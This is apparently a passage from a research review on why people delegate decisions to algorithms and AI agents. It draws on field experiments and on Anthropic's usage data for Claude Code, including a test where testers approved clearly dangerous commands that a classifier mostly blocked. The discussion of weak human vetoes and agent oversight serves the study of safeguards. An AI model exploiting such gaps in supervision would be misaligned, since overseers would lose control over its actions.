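Experiments comparing real stakes with hypothetical ones, and payment with no payment, have had mixed results. Payment reduced delegation in the bandit task of *Trust in the machine*. Greiner and colleagues, whose work Irlenbusch reviews, found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. No experiment seems to have raised the prize from, say, 2 dollars to 200 without changing the task. Such an experiment would show whether the value people place on control grows with the prize, and so whether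 the reluctance to delegate seen in the laboratory matters for large decisions.

The pricing experiment comes closest to testing commitment. Competitors found it harder to tell whether someone was using the algorithm when an override was possible, but the override also changed what the algorithm's owner could do. To isolate the effect of competitors' beliefs, a researcher would give every owner the same rights and tell only some competitors that the algorithm's choice was binding.

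People may also respond to how well they think a machine reasons. In a reasoning task by Bayer and Renou, which Irlenbusch describes, participants did better with human partners on simple problems and with AI partners on difficult ones. Human experts gave participants the same advantage as AI, so the benefit came from knowing that the partner reasoned correctly. People might therefore trust a commitment from either a machine or a person because they can predict it.

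The effect of familiarity varies between experiments. Use of the algorithm rose over 40 rounds of forecasting, fell over five games of pricing, and first fell and then rose in the Mannheim investment experiment. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* offers one explanation, from five preregistered and paid studies with 1,351 participants. Participants chose repeatedly between lotteries after hearing conflicting advice from a human source and an algorithm. They learned to prefer whichever source recommended the option that was better most of the time, even if that option was worse on average, and this often overturned their initial preference for one source.

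Suppose one option pays 1 dollar more than another in nine rounds out of ten and 20 dollars less in the tenth. Choosing it earns 1.10 dollars less per round on average, yet an adviser who recommends it will look right 90 per cent of the time. Experience can therefore make people trust a worse adviser, whether a person or a program.

The longest experiment in the table lasted three weeks, while people take years to get used to a technology. Zehnle and colleagues describe resistance to AI as "rapidly evolving", but differences between old and new studies also reflect changes in tasks and systems. Nobody appears to have run the same delegation experiment both before and after language models became widespread.

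### What a few experiments can establish

One response to these gaps is that laboratory experiments are meant to identify causes, not to measure how often people delegate in general. Irlenbusch treats them as "mechanism-identifying rather than uniformly generalizable". On this view, an experiment can show that a cause is real without showing how large its effect would be elsewhere. Field experiments have a similar limit, because their estimates depend on the particular organisation and the people who work there.

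The argument is sound for some claims. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different interfaces for instructing a machine and found large differences in honesty. The participants were Americans playing for cents, but the result still refutes the claim that how people instruct a machine has no effect on their honesty. It is also useful to a designer deciding whether to build a profit dial, even if the effect among her customers turns out to be half as large.

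The argument is weaker when an experiment lacks a clean comparison. Zhu et al. and Fernández Domingos et al. compared their participants with groups from earlier studies, so unknown differences between the samples could explain part of their results. Even a clean comparison can show a difference without showing its cause. People complied with dishonest requests less often than GPT-4 did, but guilt is only one possible reason.

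Effect sizes are essential when two mechanisms work against each other. In the collective-risk games, an agent that its owner cannot overrule may help the group by preventing retaliation and hurt it by preventing late corrections. Even if every laboratory finds both effects, whether agents help depends on which is larger. A company likewise needs both effect sizes to know whether letting employees override a model will increase their use of it by more than it worsens their decisions.

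Researchers would need comparable results to estimate such sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues call for common benchmark tasks, standard payment schemes and a shared database of experiments on people and AI. For delegation, several laboratories could run the same task with the same human and machine delegates, ask participants beforehand how well they expect each delegate to do, and vary the prize. Alekseev and Strobel suggest combining types of experiment, for instance establishing a result with a commercial system and then using a purpose-built program to find out why it occurs.

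## Laboratory choices compared with delegation in actual use

None of the 18 experiments compared earlier observed people using a system in its usual setting. Field experiments in organisations come closer because they follow staff doing their ordinary work, but most of them study how staff respond to an algorithm's advice. Organisations tend to leave the final decision to an employee, so these studies show how often people overrule an algorithm but not whether they would delegate the decision to it.

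### Staff who did not follow the algorithm

Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a Japanese business that operates drinks vending machines, where an algorithm recommended which products to stock. Workers had an incentive to raise sales but were reluctant to follow the recommendations. They said this was mainly because of the extra work, according to a summary of the research published by HKUST, a Hong Kong university (HKUST, 2022).

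In most laboratory experiments, using the algorithm takes one click and may save effort. If following it costs a worker effort worth e, she does so only when

qV − e > pV + c.

A large e is enough to make her refuse, even if she cares nothing for control and has no objection to algorithms.

The vending-machine workers were more willing to follow the algorithm once it took their own forecasts into account. In Gubaydullina and colleagues' laboratory experiment, by contrast, letting people influence an algorithm's input increased its use much less than letting them change its output. The workers may have responded less to having influence than to getting recommendations closer to what they would have done anyway, which an algorithm that uses their forecasts will tend to give.

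*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot of two algorithms in a restaurant inspection department. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was more sophisticated and also used Yelp customer reviews. Both predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did, but decisions did not improve, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations.

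The inspectors did this partly to serve other goals of the department. That could be a good reason to overrule a program that only predicts violations, but Kim and colleagues found that overruling it did not improve outcomes. In an earlier draft with the same title, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) report on interviews with 29 departments. Many had run similar pilots, and all left their staff considerable authority, which may explain why field studies of delegation are rare.

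### Screening teachers in Ghana

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) compared advice with full automation in a real hiring process at a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions. Evaluators grade each answer from 1 to 5, and applicants with at least 18 points in total can attend an assessment day.

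The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three groups. In the first, only the evaluators' grades counted. In the second, evaluators entered a grade, saw GPT-4's suggested grade and could then revise their own. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted. Different assessors, who did not know which group each candidate was in, scored the candidates on the assessment day.

| Share of all applicants | Evaluators alone | Evaluators with AI advice | AI alone |
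|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the essay stage | 59% | 65% | 89% |
| Attended the assessment day | 28% | 33% | 47% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 26% | 38% |
| Accepted it | 15% | 17% | 26% |

The figures for the two groups with AI are the results for evaluators alone plus the researchers' estimated differences. GPT-4 alone did significantly better than evaluators at every stage, while none of the gains from advice was significant. Advice also made grading 13 to 17 per cent slower.

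Evaluators made little use of the advice. When GPT-4's grade differed from an evaluator's first grade, the final grade still differed from GPT-4's 81 per cent of the time, and in more than 70 per cent of these cases the evaluator changed nothing. Awuah and colleagues relate this to algorithm aversion, but the study did not test how evaluators would respond to suggestions from a colleague. Two people independently grading the same answer agreed only 44 per cent of the time, so evaluators might have disregarded a colleague's grade just as readily. Evaluators had also settled on a grade before they saw GPT-4's, and nobody yet knew whose grades would better predict success on the assessment day.

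A detection program classified about 45 per cent of the essay answers as written by a language model. Evaluators also became more sceptical of such answers over time and were more likely to reject GPT-4's grades for them.

Full automation did better partly because GPT-4 was lenient. It passed almost nine in ten applicants, and the organisation leaves places empty when it finds too few good candidates, so inviting more people filled more places. GPT-4 also seems to have chosen better, since about 43 per cent of the applicants it passed received an offer, compared with 35 per cent of those passed by evaluators working alone.

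A fairer test compares only the highest-scoring applicants in each group, so that about the same number pass in each. Among roughly the top 50, 32 per cent received an offer when evaluators worked alone. The share was 17 points higher when GPT-4 chose alone and 8 points higher when evaluators had its advice, but the difference between these two was not significant (p = 0.26). This is good evidence that GPT-4 chose better than unaided evaluators, but weak evidence that it chose better than evaluators who had its advice.

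Full automation can also reduce performance. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm drew up analysts' lists of cases. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm drew up the lists. The managers may have known things about the cases and the analysts that the algorithm did not. In Ghana, by contrast, GPT-4 and the evaluators read the same essays.

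### Savings advice in France

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) studies a robo-adviser that a large French asset manager introduced in employee savings plans in 2017. Employees answer questions about their finances and attitude to risk, and the program proposes how to divide their savings between funds. If an employee accepts, the program carries out the proposal once. Later, it emails her when her portfolio has moved too far from the target, and she decides whether to act.

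By November 2018, 646,884 employees had access to the service through their companies. About 190,000 had started to sign up, but only 14,635, or 2.3 per cent of those with access, had subscribed. Subscribers paid a fee, and many employees rarely think about their savings plans, so the low share does not measure aversion.

Alerts did make the subscribers more likely to adjust their portfolios. They also earned about 2.6 per cent more a year after fees than people who had started to sign up but stopped. However, the researchers did not assign the service at random, and they attribute the higher returns to greater exposure to standard investment risks.

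Bianchi and Brière also estimated what subscribers would have earned if the program had adjusted their portfolios automatically. Keeping control cost them about 0.025 per cent a year on average, or 3 euros on the median account of 12,918 euros. This is far less than the 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings that participants in Owens and colleagues' experiment were willing to give up for control. The two figures measure different things, because nobody offered the French investors full automation, so they never had to decide what control was worth to them. Still, keeping a veto can cost investors little when they mostly follow the advice.

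Investors were significantly less likely to act on recommendations when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020. This resembles the way people lose confidence in a forecasting model after seeing it make errors, but investors might have stopped listening to a human adviser too.

| Study | Who decided to use the algorithm | Who had the final say | Advice or delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaguchi | The business and the researcher | Workers | Advice |
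| Kim and colleagues | The inspections department | Inspectors | Advice |
| Awuah and colleagues, assisted group | The organisation and the researchers | Evaluators | Advice |
| Awuah and colleagues, AI alone | The organisation and the researchers | GPT-4, at the essay stage | Delegation by the organisation |
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | The agency and the researchers | The algorithm, over who received which cases | Delegation by the agency |
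| Bianchi and Brière | Each investor | Each investor | Advice |

No individual in these studies could choose between making a decision and handing it over completely, the choice at the centre of the laboratory research. People who use AI agents make a choice closer to this one every day.

### How much freedom users give coding agents

An AI agent can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as produce text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic collected the data below, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could let it continue without asking.

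Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Experience with Claude Code | Sessions with all actions approved automatically | Turns in which the user interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New users | About 20% | About 5% |
| Experienced users | Over 40% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. New users are those with fewer than 50 sessions in the approval figures and about 10 sessions in the interruption figures. The 40 per cent figure is for users with 750 sessions.

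Experienced users therefore gave the agent more freedom but interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving every command, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stopping it when it goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases.

This looks like the opposite of losing trust after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, but the comparison is between people with different amounts of experience. Users who disliked the agent's mistakes may have left before reaching 750 sessions. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the beginning, and they may also have been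 doing harder work, which needs more correction.

The median period of independent work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Users may not be making much of a decision even when they approve each action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate does not show that users were careless, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless.

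Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do a coding task. Partway through, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that checks actions in place of the user blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

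The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The result still suggests that a veto is a poor safeguard if people have to consider using it hundreds of times. These testers hardly used their veto when they needed it, unlike participants in the pricing experiment, who changed recommendations more often than was good for them.

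All this evidence comes from a company that sells the agent and benefits if customers trust it to work alone. The August article also defends a commercial decision to let the classifier review actions by default. The users chose the product. Claude itself classified much of the usage data, such as the difficulty of tasks and the reasons for interruptions.

There is less independent evidence. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed their own study of roughly 250,000 conversations between users and Claude from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, however, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it. By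 the definitions used here, much of this is advice. The researchers were free to publish unwelcome results, but they saw only totals that Claude had produced by classifying the conversations, so they could not check its classifications against the original text.

Anthropic also cites two outside studies of agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent.

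### Long and open-ended tasks

A laboratory participant usually delegates a forecast, a set of images or a short game. Someone who asks an agent to build a website delegates many decisions, some of which she has not thought of. If she checks each one, she loses much of the time she hoped to save. People should therefore delegate more than they do in the laboratory, where making the decision themselves takes little effort.

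Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 actions is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39 per cent.

A user who understands this may refuse to delegate a long task even though she would delegate any single step of it. Being able to interrupt the agent reduces the risk, so she may let it start a task that she would not trust it to finish alone.

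Anthropic's data suggest that people supervise long tasks less closely. Among customers who use its models through their own software, 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. But different people bring different tasks, and these data would not show a review at the end. None of the studies described here randomly assigned people short or long versions of the same work to compare how much they delegated.

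People can also divide a task instead of delegating all of it. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions found that users made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's survey of its own employees found that they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent. An experiment that offers only full delegation or none would miss most of what these people do.

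### Accuracy that nobody knows

Many experiments tell participants how accurate the algorithm is. At work, people often have no such figure, and a program's record on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on the next. Whether people delegate more or less without this information depends on what they expect of the algorithm. When given no performance information, most participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 study chose the model, but only a third of the managers in Dargnies and colleagues' study delegated.

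Laboratory studies, such as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's, have tested this difference fairly well. None of the field experiments described here varied whether staff knew the program's record, although doing so would be easy. The organisation in Ghana could now show evaluators how well GPT-4's past grades predicted success and see whether they followed its advice more often.

How easily people can check the work also matters. A programmer can run an agent's code to see if it works. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Its usage figures for coding may therefore overstate how willing people would be to delegate in those fields, or could understate it if people accept answers they cannot check.

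### Jobs and legal liability

Most laboratory participants risk a few euros at most. Under the decision rule, higher stakes favour a better algorithm unless the value of control grows in proportion. Liability complicates this. Suppose a mistake costs the person in charge a penalty L if she made the decision herself and M if she let the algorithm make it. She delegates when

qV − (1 − q)M > pV − (1 − p)L + c.

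If the penalties are equal, this simplifies to (q − p)(V + L) > c, so a penalty has the same effect as a larger prize and favours the more accurate algorithm. If people punish a machine's mistakes more severely, the effect can reverse. With V at 10 euros, p at 0.6, q at 0.7 and both penalties at 10 euros, deciding herself is worth 2 euros and delegating 4. If M, the penalty for the algorithm's mistakes, rises to 20 euros, delegating is worth only 1 euro, and she should refuse even if she doesn't value control.

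Participants in Feier and colleagues' study were, if anything, more lenient towards people whose machine had failed, but could take away only 4 euros. No study described here exposed people to a lawsuit or dismissal for delegating. Employers and courts might judge a doctor or lawyer quite differently from how one participant judges another.

Experiments can put real jobs at stake, though usually not the job of the person who delegates. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, some of whom could choose between a human and an AI interviewer. The applicants had a lot to lose, but they did not delegate the hiring decisions, which people made.

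The Stanford group's finding suggests that high stakes do not stop people from turning to AI. People were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. But someone who asks about a contract can still ignore the answer, so the finding is not evidence that they would let an agent sign the contract.

### Requirements and defaults

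Laboratory participants can usually refuse to use an algorithm, but employees may have to use one because their manager wants them to. Recruiters who adopt generative AI often feel they have little choice. Requiring staff to use a program will raise recorded use above what a laboratory experiment would predict, but it may not change decisions much if they can still overrule the program, as the evaluators in Ghana did. Employees may also use AI less than they would like if they worry that relying on it will make them look bad.

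*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, addresses this difference most directly. Their field experiment recorded whether people booked manually or with an algorithm, both during the experiment and afterwards. They conclude that forcing people to use an algorithm can encourage them to adopt it. A period of required use may work by giving people experience they would otherwise avoid. However, Gaudeul and Giannetti's participants had to trade with an algorithm for a week, and most then declined to keep it.

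A requirement may also leave some behaviour unchanged, such as the amount of cheating in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments.

Defaults lie between a free choice and a requirement. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had set a different one. Someone who now lets the agent act without asking may have decided to trust it or may never have looked at the settings. A rise in autonomous use after that date would therefore be poor evidence that people's preferences had changed.

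### Programs that keep changing

Most experiments use a program whose quality stays the same, so participants can use its past results to judge how well it will do next. But developers of commercial agents release new models every few months or more often. Users may underuse a new model because they remember the old one's errors, or miss a new weakness because they trusted the old one.

Suppose a user has seen an agent succeed in 70 of 100 tasks, and an update then raises its success rate to 90 per cent. The agent succeeds in 18 of the next 20 tasks. If she gives every task equal weight, she will estimate its success rate at 88 out of 120, or 73 per cent. Equal weighting is sensible for a program that doesn't change, but here it makes her estimate far too low. Giving older results less weight would improve the estimate, but if the update had changed little, she would be discounting useful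 evidence.

Anthropic found that the longest periods of independent work grew smoothly across model releases. This fits the idea that users take time to adjust to better models, but users may also have attempted larger tasks, and the product was improving between releases.

Laboratory research has examined only parts of this problem. Berger and colleagues studied algorithms that visibly learn, and Biswas and colleagues studied how people adjust when the task changes. Researchers could study the problem more directly by replacing the program halfway through an experiment with a better or worse one, telling only some participants, and measuring how long each group took to change what it delegated.
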